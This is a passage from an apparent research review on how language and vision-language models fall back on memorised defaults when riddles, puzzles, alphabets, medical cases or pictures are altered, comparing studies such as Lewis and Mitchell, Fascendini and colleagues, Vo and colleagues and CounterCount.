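The models first learned to repeat whatever the premise named. This works for the Eiffel Tower question, where the answer is the country in the premise, but not for the question about language. With more training, they learned to handle changes to the first link but got worse at changes to the second. They never did well with irrelevant premises. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same models to write out both links of an ordinary question. Accuracy reached 100%, so fine-tuning in general was not what damaged the models' performance.

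These small models relied too much on the premise, whereas the commercial models relied on it too little. Yamin and colleagues suggest that factual post-training explains the difference, although they did not test this directly. If they are right, some of the commercial models' overriding of premises comes from training meant to keep answers true, not from the frequency of facts in pretraining text.

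When the researchers mixed changed-fact examples into the small models' initial training instead, accuracy approached 100% even on the worst of the three kinds of question. The models learned faster when a special marker identified these examples. This suggests that a model can learn when to disregard a fact, but may learn this much more easily alongside the facts than afterwards. The result may not apply to large models, because an artificial network in which every question takes two steps is very different from ordinary language.

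### The dispute over reordered alphabets

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change into another and makes the same change to a new string. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including this one. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might be reproducing patterns from its training text. They tested the model with reordered alphabets and with larger steps between letters.

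One of the reordered alphabets begins x y l k w and ends p d i c s e. In this alphabet, if b f z t becomes b f z n, then p d i c should become p d i s, because s follows c. A model that used the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reports a larger comparison. Lewis and Mitchell moved two to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the alphabet with a sequence of symbols, and tested 263 people and three GPT models. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right and GPT-4 got 45.2%. People did about equally well whatever the alphabet, while the models did much worse when it changed. GPT-4 almost always correctly named the letter before or after a given one, so it had apparently understood the new order. Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models lack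 general, robust reasoning and depend on similarity to their training data. On more complex problems, people also did badly and the contrast was weaker.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that language models struggle with these problems because they are poor at counting, which is needed to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. GPT-4 did significantly worse than people on its own, but when it could write and run code to look up the positions, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. GPT-4 with code still got 50 of 120 problems wrong, but 23 of those answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. People's errors included a similar share of such answers.

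Lewis and Mitchell answer that a solver can say which letter follows p without knowing that p is the 21st letter. This is convincing for single steps, and GPT-4's success in naming neighbouring letters supports it. It is less convincing for problems with a step of two, where the solver has to notice how far apart the letters are. People also did worse on these problems.

The experiment with code has its own weaknesses. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length, so the improvement could have come from the reasoning as well as the counting. The improvement also doesn't show whether the original problem was counting or interference from the ordinary alphabet. Code would help with either, because a program can count letters and looks them up in the list it receives, whatever their usual order.

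One group of errors fits the second explanation quite well. In ten problems, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a step of two. It got nine wrong, each time assuming the step was one instead of using code to measure it. Webb and colleagues present this as further evidence of trouble with counting. But such puzzles usually use a step of one, so GPT-4 may have defaulted to that without trying to count.

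Another result from Lewis and Mitchell is difficult to attribute to counting. They gave people and models grids of digits with one cell missing. When the empty cell was not always in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's accuracy did not fall. In a separate check, GPT-4 located the empty cell correctly in all nine positions. Filling the last cell may be easier for a model that writes text from left to right, because it only requires continuing the pattern. The failure would then come from the unfamiliar format rather than from poor counting or a general inability to see analogies.

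### Are the changed versions simply harder?

Changing a rule can make a task longer as well as less familiar. Musicians often find a note in an unusual key by recalling it in the usual key and then shifting it, which adds a step. That extra step could partly explain GPT-4's drop from 64.3% to 44.9% on melodies in other keys. Wu and colleagues respond that a model that understood the melody abstractly would not need the extra step, so taking it may itself show that the model depends on the usual key.

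Comparing changed rules with one another is more informative than comparing each with the usual rule. GPT-4 was far more accurate at adding in base 8 than in base 9, which is less common but uses the same procedure, with a carry at nine instead of eight. It also did better in base 16 than in base 11, even though base 16 needs six digits beyond the familiar ten and base 11 needs only one. All four models showed both differences, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and difficulty alone would not produce this pattern.

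The compass task similarly compares two swaps. Swapping north and south is no harder than swapping east and west, but several plotting programs already use the north-south swap. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 71% after the north-south swap and 23% after the east-west swap. GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 also did better with the north-south swap. Claude 1.3 scored 50% after the north-south swap and 71% after the east-west swap, so what counts as familiar may differ between models.

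GPT-4's improvement with worked examples also shows that it was capable of more than its first scores suggest. When it worked step by step, one example raised its accuracy on base-8 addition from 60.2% to 97.3%, and 16 examples raised its accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. Examples can teach a model a new procedure or prompt it to use one it already has, but a single example is unlikely to have taught GPT-4 how to add.

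Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they expect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules if hurried, though not necessarily if they had time to think and revise. The steady scores of Lewis and Mitchell's participants are consistent with this. Those participants had roughly two minutes for each problem, while the GPT models had to answer immediately. The comparison shows that people can handle the reordered alphabets when they have time, but it does not show how models would do with a similar opportunity to reason.

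## Well-known puzzles with one detail changed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The explanation is that Friday is his horse's name. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, it no longer needs this explanation, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still answers that the horse is called Friday is giving the default answer to the original riddle.

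Base-9 addition is at least as hard as ordinary addition, but the altered riddle is easier than the original, so a model that fails the altered riddle probably has the ability to solve it. The model may instead have overlooked the one changed word or treated it as a mistake.

### Thirty riddles without their tricks

Fascendini and colleagues introduce their test with this example, but in the version they gave to models, the cowboy arrives on Sunday and stays one night. In another pair, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and get one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version, they catch four fish. In a third pair, three girls share one umbrella and stay dry because it isn't raining. In the altered version, they have three umbrellas and it is raining.

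Each model answered all 60 questions ten times, giving one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240. People answered six questions each on paper, with no time limit.

The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, but scores varied widely between models. The last column of the table shows how many of the 30 originals each model could recite almost word for word.

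| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
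| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

Excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models averaged about 46% on the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the originals and lowest on the altered versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23 points lower than Opus on the originals and 23 points higher on the altered versions.

The models responded to the changes, but less than people did. They gave a trick reading for 82.7% of the original riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones, while people gave one for 63.3% and 11.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was again an outlier, with trick readings for an estimated 3.4% of the altered riddles, compared with 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

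### Does knowing the original make matters worse?

To test how well the models knew the original riddles, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each riddle and asked it to continue word for word. A pilot had shown that the first 20% was often too little to identify the riddle. After 60%, the rest was mostly a stock question such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess without knowing the riddle. The researchers scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real text, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly verbatim. All nine models completed a riddle about an echo, but there were other riddles that no model completed.

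Models that recited more riddles were also more accurate on the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The researchers then compared recall with accuracy riddle by riddle, adjusting for riddle difficulty and model ability. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the original riddle but 0.76 times as high on the altered one. For example, an 85% chance of solving an original would rise to about 89%, while a 50% chance of solving an altered version would fall to about 43%.

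This is better evidence than a riddle's general fame because it measures how well a particular model knows a particular riddle. Inability does not easily explain it either, since knowing the original should not make it harder to work out that Sunday plus one night is Monday. But the effect is modest, and the study did not manipulate recall, so another factor that varies with recall could be responsible. Good recall also does not make the error inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same number of riddles but their scores on the altered versions differed by 51 points.

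### Puzzles made trivial

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, also altered 97 well-known logic and mathematics puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some work. The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them become maroon.

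In another puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers, each opening or closing a different set, and ten lockers end up open. In the altered version, only the first two people walk past. The first opens every locker and the second closes every other one, which leaves 50 open, but a Gemini model still answered ten.

All ten models did worse on the trivial versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had the smallest drop, from 87.6% to 74.2%. Four human graders found assumptions or steps carried over from the original puzzle in 63 of GPT-4o's 78 wrong answers and in 32 of the 39 wrong answers from o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. In 22 cases, o1 reproduced the original solution almost exactly. Default errors therefore probably make up much of the drop, though a carried-over step does not always lead to the original puzzle's answer. On the chameleon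 puzzle, for example, o1 worked through the original proof with the new numbers and correctly answered yes, without using the simpler solution of pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons.

The drop is a poor estimate of how often altered puzzles generally fool models, because the set consists of edits that had already fooled large models. Malek and colleagues told the puzzle writers to check that large models still gave the original solution, and to try a different edit if the models did not.

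The researchers rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles with new wording and settings but the same logic, to test whether models failed because of the logic or because of the resemblance to well-known puzzles. The chameleons became football fans, of whom 31 support Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. If a model can solve this version but not the one with chameleons, it can do the reasoning, and the familiar text must be causing the failure. The table gives the percentage correct on these 64 puzzles for five of the nine models tested.

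| Model | Original | Trivial version | Trivial version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better on the reworded puzzles, by between 5 and 19 points. That supports the explanation by resemblance, but the way the puzzles were selected favours this result. The researchers had chosen trivial puzzles that fooled models. They then had a model reword each puzzle and solve its own version, and started again if it failed, so every reworded puzzle could be solved by at least one model.

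The comparison may also understate the effect. The football version still has three groups, pairwise meetings and a switch to the third, so a model might recognize the chameleon puzzle in it. This could be why o1 missed 41% of puzzles that were meant to be obvious. Difficulty with the logic or problems with the questions could also have contributed, and the scores don't show how much each factor matters.

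In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 standard puzzles. In one variant, a man has to measure out four litres with a set of jugs, but one jug already holds exactly four litres, so he doesn't need to pour at all. Models solved the standard puzzles almost perfectly. On the variants, six commercial models, whose answers were checked by three people, scored from 29.5% (GPT-4o) to 59.7% (o3). Five smaller open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%.

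These scores are probably somewhat too low, because the graders accepted only answers equivalent to the official one. In one variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The official answer is that the dog is bald. The familiar answer, that the river was frozen, fits badly with a hot day, but other explanations are surely possible, and the graders would have marked those wrong too. The researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the range of possible answers. They also classified errors in the models' reasoning steps by type, such as an unsupported assumption, but not by whether the final answer matched the original puzzle's. The accuracies therefore show that small changes cause trouble for models, but can't be used to calculate how often models fall back on the original answer.

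### Altered medical cases

In a riddle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital exclaims, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The surgeon is his mother, which many people fail to consider. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, described an altered version when it announced a 2025 study by Soffer, Sorin and colleagues. The researchers stated outright that the boy's father was the surgeon, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. The riddle became famous for exposing the assumption that surgeons are men, so a model's default answer is now the one that corrects that assumption.

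The same researchers changed a standard case in medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the changed version, the parents have already agreed to the transfusion. Many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal. The announcement gives no rates for either case, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which familiar cues point to the wrong answer. The questions test for what psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect, in which a habitual method keeps someone from seeing a better one. In one question, a patient takes blood thinners, a common cause of bleeding in the brain, but has no brain. GPT-4o still considered a brain bleed possible.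 In another, the obvious limb for measuring blood pressure was missing, and o1 proposed measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek R1, scored 52%. The questions have no unaltered versions for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the misleading cues. The answer key may also contain errors, since most of the physicians gave a different answer on 20 of the questions. Kim and colleagues argue that ambiguous questions should produce inconsistent answers, but R1 was consistently right on 45% of those 20 and consistently wrong on 40%. This is some evidence against ambiguity, but a mistake in the key would also make a model look consistently wrong. The researchers found no pattern of such mistakes when they read the eight questions that both R1 and the physicians clearly missed.

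*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 matched pairs of medical cases covering 49 diseases. A language model made the second case in each pair by replacing the symptoms that pointed to one disease with symptoms of a competing one, leaving the rest unchanged. When GPT-5 had diagnosed the original case correctly, it gave the same diagnosis for the altered case 51.9% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 60.9%. These figures leave out the pairs whose original case the model got wrong, so they are not bias rates in the sense used so far.

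That exclusion removes many cases, because GPT-5 diagnosed only 54.3% of the originals correctly. Among those, it also diagnosed the altered version correctly about 29% of the time, and roughly 19% of the time it gave a diagnosis that was neither the original nor the new one. Nearly three-quarters of its mistakes were therefore the original diagnosis. If the altered cases had confused GPT-5 and it had guessed at random among the 49 diseases, it would hardly ever have chosen the original.

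The way the pairs were built also provides a rough check of comprehension. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 judged whether each altered case supported its new diagnosis, and the researchers kept only pairs that at least two of the three approved. So two of the models that kept giving the old diagnosis had often accepted the new one when it was proposed to them. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% of them sound.

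It is less certain that pretraining frequency causes these errors. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the two competing diseases had been almost equally probable, so the original diagnosis was not simply the more common one. Most of the details in the altered case also come from a patient who had the original disease. A model that gave the decisive symptoms about the same weight as the others would therefore make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues report that in over 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning ignored the decisive symptoms altogether.

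### Could the model suspect a misquotation?

Someone who types an almost exact copy of a famous riddle may well have misremembered it. If most such users want the answer to the original, then giving that answer is helpful, and a test that marks it wrong penalizes a sensible response. Fascendini and colleagues discuss a related objection, that expecting a trick in a question that looks like a riddle is sound statistical inference. They reply that models still fail to check whether the content calls for a trick. This doesn't fully answer the point about misquotation, because a model could check the content, notice that it doesn't fit the riddle, and conclude that the user misquoted it.

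Their scoring deals with part of the problem. They had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but found while grading that some trick answers also fit the altered wording, so they counted these as correct. One such answer was that the cowboy's horse is called Sunday and that he left on a Monday. Roughly 5% of the models' answers to altered riddles were trick answers that fit the new wording, and about 45% were trick answers that did not. However, more lenient scoring cannot show whether a model deliberately answered a different question.

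The human results and the reworded puzzles of Malek and colleagues both leave open whether models fail because they take an altered puzzle for a misquotation and correct it. People seldom looked for a trick in the altered riddles, which shows that a closing "How is this possible?" does not force readers to look for one. But the participants did not know the originals, so they could not suspect a misquotation. Rewording the puzzles would also help a model that corrects apparent misquotations, because the text would no longer resemble anything it could be misquoting.

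The models' explanations are more revealing, and they support different interpretations. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues altered a puzzle about three ants on the corners of a triangle. Each ant chooses a direction at random, and the solver must find the chance that two of them collide. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. Three commercial models gave the original answer of 3/4. One wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which is a reasonable correction because nobody can choose at random from a single option.

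Other explanations don't look like attempts to correct a mistake in the question. One riddle asks which of three rooms is safest. One room contains a raging fire, another has trained shooters, and the third has lions that have not eaten for three years and must be dead. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed this to three days, a model repeated the new figure and asserted that lions cannot survive that long. The lions' room may still be a defensible choice given the alternatives, but the model invented a false fact to justify the old answer instead of treating "days" as a slip for "years".

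One of o1's answers is harder to classify. In the Linda problem, a well-known test of reasoning about probability, people must judge whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely because it includes the second. In the version by Malek and colleagues, the description states that Linda is active in the movement, and the second option is only that she is active in it. The second option is therefore certain, yet o1 chose the bank teller. It set out the options "in the classic form" and explained why the first was correct there, without mentioning that the user's options were different. o1 may have treated the change as a misquotation, but a user could not tell from the answer whether it had.

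Researchers can also use the prompt to try to rule out misquotation, as Jang and colleagues did by telling models that their problems contained no typographical errors. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar attempt with 158 subtly modified problems, on which models' scores often fell by more than half. Prompts intended to stop models from treating the changes as typos helped somewhat, but they also tended to lower scores on the original problems. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five open models not to use memorized solutions or assume standard interpretations. Accuracy on the variants rose by only 4.7 to 10.1 points, and some of that gain may have come from the prompt's other instructions, which were to reread the question and check the answer.

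If suspected misquotation were the main cause, these instructions should have helped far more, unless the models failed to follow them. A model that suspects a misquotation could also answer the question as written and mention the famous version. Fascendini and colleagues set aside mixed answers and missing responses, which together made up under 2% of the total, although their prompt asked for a single definitive answer. Suspecting a misquotation is least reasonable in the transfusion case, because a user who writes that the parents have agreed is most likely describing the situation rather than misquoting a textbook.

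## Reporting what an object usually looks like

A user who types out a famous riddle may have misremembered it, but a photograph doesn't raise that doubt. A vision-language model that says a three-legged chicken has two legs has described chickens in general instead of the one in the picture. Models often make this error, but the rate depends a good deal on which pictures researchers use.

### From picture to answer

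A vision-language model converts a picture into a form its language model can process. In LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model that Vo and colleagues examined, a network called a vision encoder divides the picture into patches and represents them as lists of 1,152 numbers. A projection then converts these into lists of 896 numbers, the size the language model uses. These shorter lists are the image tokens, which the language model receives together with the tokens of the question. For each token of its answer, the language model gives every earlier token a weight, called *attention*, that determines how much that token contributes.

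The model can then count the legs it finds among the image tokens, or it can recognize a chicken, perhaps from the head and feathers alone, and recall that chickens have two legs. Both methods give the same answer on ordinary pictures, so a perfect score on those pictures doesn't show that a model can count legs.

### Seven kinds of altered picture

Vo and colleagues used image generators to add one leg to each of 91 animals and to change the logos on cars and shoes. The generators sometimes drew the usual version instead. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, often drew four rings when asked for an Audi logo with five, so the researchers reviewed every picture by hand. They used code to draw the other five subjects. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", and the table shows the average results of the five models.

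| Subject | Typical change | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | A third leg on a bird, a fifth on a mammal | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% | 93.45% |
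| Optical illusions | Circles that really do differ in size | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Mean | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The overall means understate how often models fell back on what they had learned. Half of the illusion pictures were unaltered, so the well-known answer was correct. The researchers invented the patterned grids, so the expected answer came from the neighbouring cells rather than from training. Excluding illusions and grids, mean accuracy across the other five subjects was 9.2% and the mean bias rate was 87.5%.

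Some of the details, though, would be hard to count even if the models had no expectation of how the object usually looks. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and a car's badge takes up very little of the photograph. The models got 0.44% of the car logos right, against 17.57% of the shoe logos. Their perfect score on the unaltered pictures may come from recall alone.

The animals are better evidence, since counting to three or five should be easy. Moondream-2B, a two-billion-parameter model trained to mark each object's position, counted the legs correctly in 74.36% of cases, so the extra legs were visible enough for a small model to find.

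People could also see the changes if they had enough time. Vo and colleagues showed the animal pictures to 78 participants for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. At 0.2 seconds, people got 50.00% of the altered pictures right and gave the usual number of legs for 34.44%. At 2 seconds, they got 93.75% right and gave the usual number for 5.00%. So people also make default errors when they see a picture only briefly. Because participants saw only animals, their results should be compared with the models' 2.12% accuracy on animals, not the models' 17.05% average across all seven kinds of picture.

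### Illusions that are not illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of equal size look unequal because of the circles around them. Vo and colleagues also drew a version in which the two circles really are unequal. Across six kinds of illusion, including this one, GPT-4.1 answered correctly on 92.17% of the originals but only 5.05% of the altered versions. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) named this kind of mistake, in which a model reports an illusion where there is none. As with the surgeon riddle, the model defaults to the answer that corrects a famous human mistake.

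All five models averaged close to 50% across the two versions, which is what a model would score by always giving the same answer to both. The models therefore barely distinguished a real illusion from an imitation. They may have recalled the textbook answer without comparing the circles, or they may have compared them, failed to see the difference, and given the textbook answer by default. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model that did not favor the textbook answer, scoring 42.68% on the originals and 65.91% on the altered versions.

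### A test with smaller counts

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures to separate default errors from poor counting. The pictures in each pair differ only in the number of one part. The altered pictures include a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a parrot with four legs. They kept most of the counts small and checked by hand that the changed parts were clearly visible. Sixteen models, 14 of them with open weights, chose from four options that always included the true count and the usual one.

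The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. On the altered pictures, the models gave the usual count 39.1% of the time and some other wrong count 11.4% of the time, so 77% of their errors were default errors. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, this share would have been about 33%. The pattern was the same when the models had to supply the number themselves: 46.8% of their answers were correct and 39.3% were the usual count.

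The comparison somewhat overstates human accuracy. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 participants, which removed individual mistakes. The participants had also all passed a qualifying test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect strange animals. But the human scores do show that the pictures are clear, which is mainly why Alzahrani and colleagues needed them.

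Counting ability still matters in this test. Accuracy on the altered pictures fell as the number of parts to count increased, from 69% for two parts to 20% for seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures showed no such decline, which is consistent with the models recalling the usual number of parts instead of counting.

Models were much more likely to give the usual count when a part was missing than when one was added. The bias rate was 64% to 67% for removed parts and 22% to 36% for added parts. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. Giving the usual count may also be more reasonable when a part is missing, because one leg of a cat often hides another in ordinary photographs. A cat with three visible legs therefore usually has four, but a cat with five visible legs would be abnormal from any angle.

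Accuracy also varied widely by subject. Models got 20% of the altered bugs right and gave the usual count for 73%, while for houses and other buildings they got 82% right and gave the usual count for 9%. Insects nearly always have six legs, while the number of chimneys on a cottage varies, so the results fit the idea that a stronger default is harder to override. They don't prove it, because insects' legs are also thin and numerous, which may make them harder to count, and the researchers did not measure how often each count appears in training data.

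### Why the two studies report different levels

The format of the questions explains little of the gap between 17.05% and 49.5%. Vo and colleagues asked for a number, and when Alzahrani and colleagues also asked for one, accuracy fell by less than three points.

The choice of pictures probably matters much more. Vo and colleagues changed a single element, often one of many, while the newer test mostly uses small counts and sometimes makes large changes, such as adding four heads. On flags, models got 9.25% right in the earlier test, where each flag had one star or stripe too many or too few, and 78% in the newer test, which includes a Japanese flag with two red circles. Alzahrani and colleagues criticize the earlier test for its high counts and geometric shapes, which make it hard to tell whether a model defaulted to the usual answer or couldn't perceive the picture accurately.

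Image quality may also have contributed, since the newer test used a more recent image generator. But it cannot explain the results for animals, because people recognized nearly all of the extra legs within two seconds.

The two studies also tested different models. The original five date from early 2025, while the sixteen in the newer test include several from 2026. When Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, it scored 30.72%, well above the other models they had tested. Most of its advantage came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%, and it scored only 4.76% on animals. That suggests better models alone would not close the gap, but the two studies have no model in common, so we can't tell how much each difference between them contributes.

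### Is the right count available to the model?

A model might say that a five-legged dog has four legs because its vision encoder never registered the fifth, in which case stored knowledge would have nothing to override. Vo and colleagues checked this in LLaVA-OneVision-S by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the model's internal activations. They used 5,598 pictures for training and 696 for testing.

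| Where the numbers came from | Mammals: 4 or 5 legs | Plain drawings: 4 or 5 rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| After the projection | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Last layer of the language model | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The model answered "4" for almost every mammal, although the probe could usually detect the change even at the last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder captures the change but the language model overrides it with memorized knowledge.

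This is reasonable evidence that the information is present, but weaker evidence about why the model fails to use it. A probe trained on thousands of edited pictures may have learned to detect traces of the editing instead of the extra leg. The rectangles avoid that problem because they weren't edited, and the probe was nearly perfect on them. But the model also did poorly on the rectangles, where no familiar object could mislead it, so at least some of its trouble with legs is probably a general difficulty with counting. Its language model has only half a billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently.

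Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35.2% more attention when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%. Low attention to the parts may cause the errors, or the models may simply attend more to parts that are easy to see. To find out, the researchers doubled or tripled the weight of the relevant image tokens in some of the components that compute attention. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across the 14 open models.

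This adds no information to the picture, so the gain supports the view that the models had evidence they were not using. But the gain is small, and it is somewhat inflated because the researchers marked the regions by hand and reported the best of 12 settings for each model. Attending to the right place is also not always enough. Vo and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered four. Intervening inside a network as it processes pictures of recoloured objects tests the cause more directly.

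### Making the model look

If recognizing the subject triggers the default answer, hiding the subject should make that answer less common. Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background of their pictures, which lowered the bias rate from 75.70% to 35.12% and raised mean accuracy by 21.09 points to 38.14%. Accuracy rose by only about half as much as the bias rate fell, because other wrong answers increased from about 7% to 27%. The background was prompting the usual answer, but many models could not count correctly without it.

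Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the counted parts, and accuracy rose by only 4.3 points. They point out that an unblurred leg or feather can still reveal that the subject is a bird. Their models also started with fewer default errors, which left less room for improvement.

Naming the subject in the question seems to matter less than showing it. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words like "parrot" with "animal" and found almost no change. Vo and colleagues instead added names to neutral questions for two models, and accuracy fell by an average of 4.75 points. About half of that loss came from the chess questions, while accuracy on animals stayed at 0.09%. The two results are compatible if a name adds little once the picture makes the subject obvious.

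Models might also take "How many legs does this parrot have?" as a question about parrots in general. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the model in writing that some images were altered and told it to count only what it saw. This rules out the general reading, but it raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. A similar instruction from Vo and colleagues added 1.87 points on their pictures. Misunderstanding the question is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

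Reasoning before answering helped about as much. In a single run, turning on reasoning mode raised the multiple-choice scores of four open models in the newer test by an average of 3.8 points. Blurring, the warning, reasoning and increased attention each closed roughly a tenth of the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures.

Vo and colleagues also compared answers by the length of the reasoning. As reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then declined, while default errors kept getting rarer. Very long reasoning therefore tended to end in some other wrong answer. The models determined how long they reasoned and may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures, so the decline doesn't show that longer reasoning does harm. OpenAI's o3 wrote no reasoning for 36.1% of the questions, which shows that a reasoning model does not always reason about a picture that looks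 familiar.

### Crops and enlarged views

Some systems can crop or enlarge part of a picture before answering. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such views help. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, covers missing object parts, counts, fashion logos, everyday objects, and brain scans in which the tumour has the contrast of a different type of scan. An extension, PriVE-Tools, repeats the questions with a crop of the altered region or a zoom panel (an enlarged view alongside the full picture).

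The benefit depended on the model. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the altered picture alone.

| | Crop | Zoom panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Six open models, average | −3.6 | −3.0 |

The effect also depended on the kind of question. Averaged over all eight models, crops raised accuracy on everyday objects by 4.4 points. Both views lowered accuracy on counting, and the smaller drop, with the zoom panel, was 3.1 points. A close-up can make a changed colour obvious, but the model still has to count the wings or legs it shows.

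Zoom panels raised accuracy on the brain scans by 5.3 points and reduced default errors by 10.5 points. About half of the avoided default errors became unclear or evasive answers, so the 10.5-point drop overstates how much better the models interpreted the scans. Even the unaltered brain scans were hard, with a mean accuracy of 53.4%.

The prompts in this study stated the usual fact before asking the question, and the researchers turned reasoning off where they could. This makes it a stress test, so GPT-5's 46.7% on altered pictures is not comparable with scores from neutral questions. The changes in the table are more informative because each compares the same question with and without the additional view. They may still overestimate the benefit, since the researchers placed the crops around regions they already knew to be relevant, while a model working alone would have to suspect that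 something was unusual and then find it.

Models often fail to examine an image more closely. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming, but it used them on only 29.66% of the questions. When it used them, its accuracy averaged 51.59% across the seven subjects but was only 8.33% on animals. The low score on animals is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that a closer view does not solve counting.

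Showing models the original picture next to the altered one also had mixed effects. In the study by Sun and colleagues, this raised accuracy on counting by 12.1 points but lowered accuracy on missing parts by 17.4 points. Vo and colleagues asked whether two animals shown side by side had the same number of legs, and models correctly answered no only 11.76% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. Some of these errors may come from a general tendency to answer yes, which is why Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions.

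### Newer models

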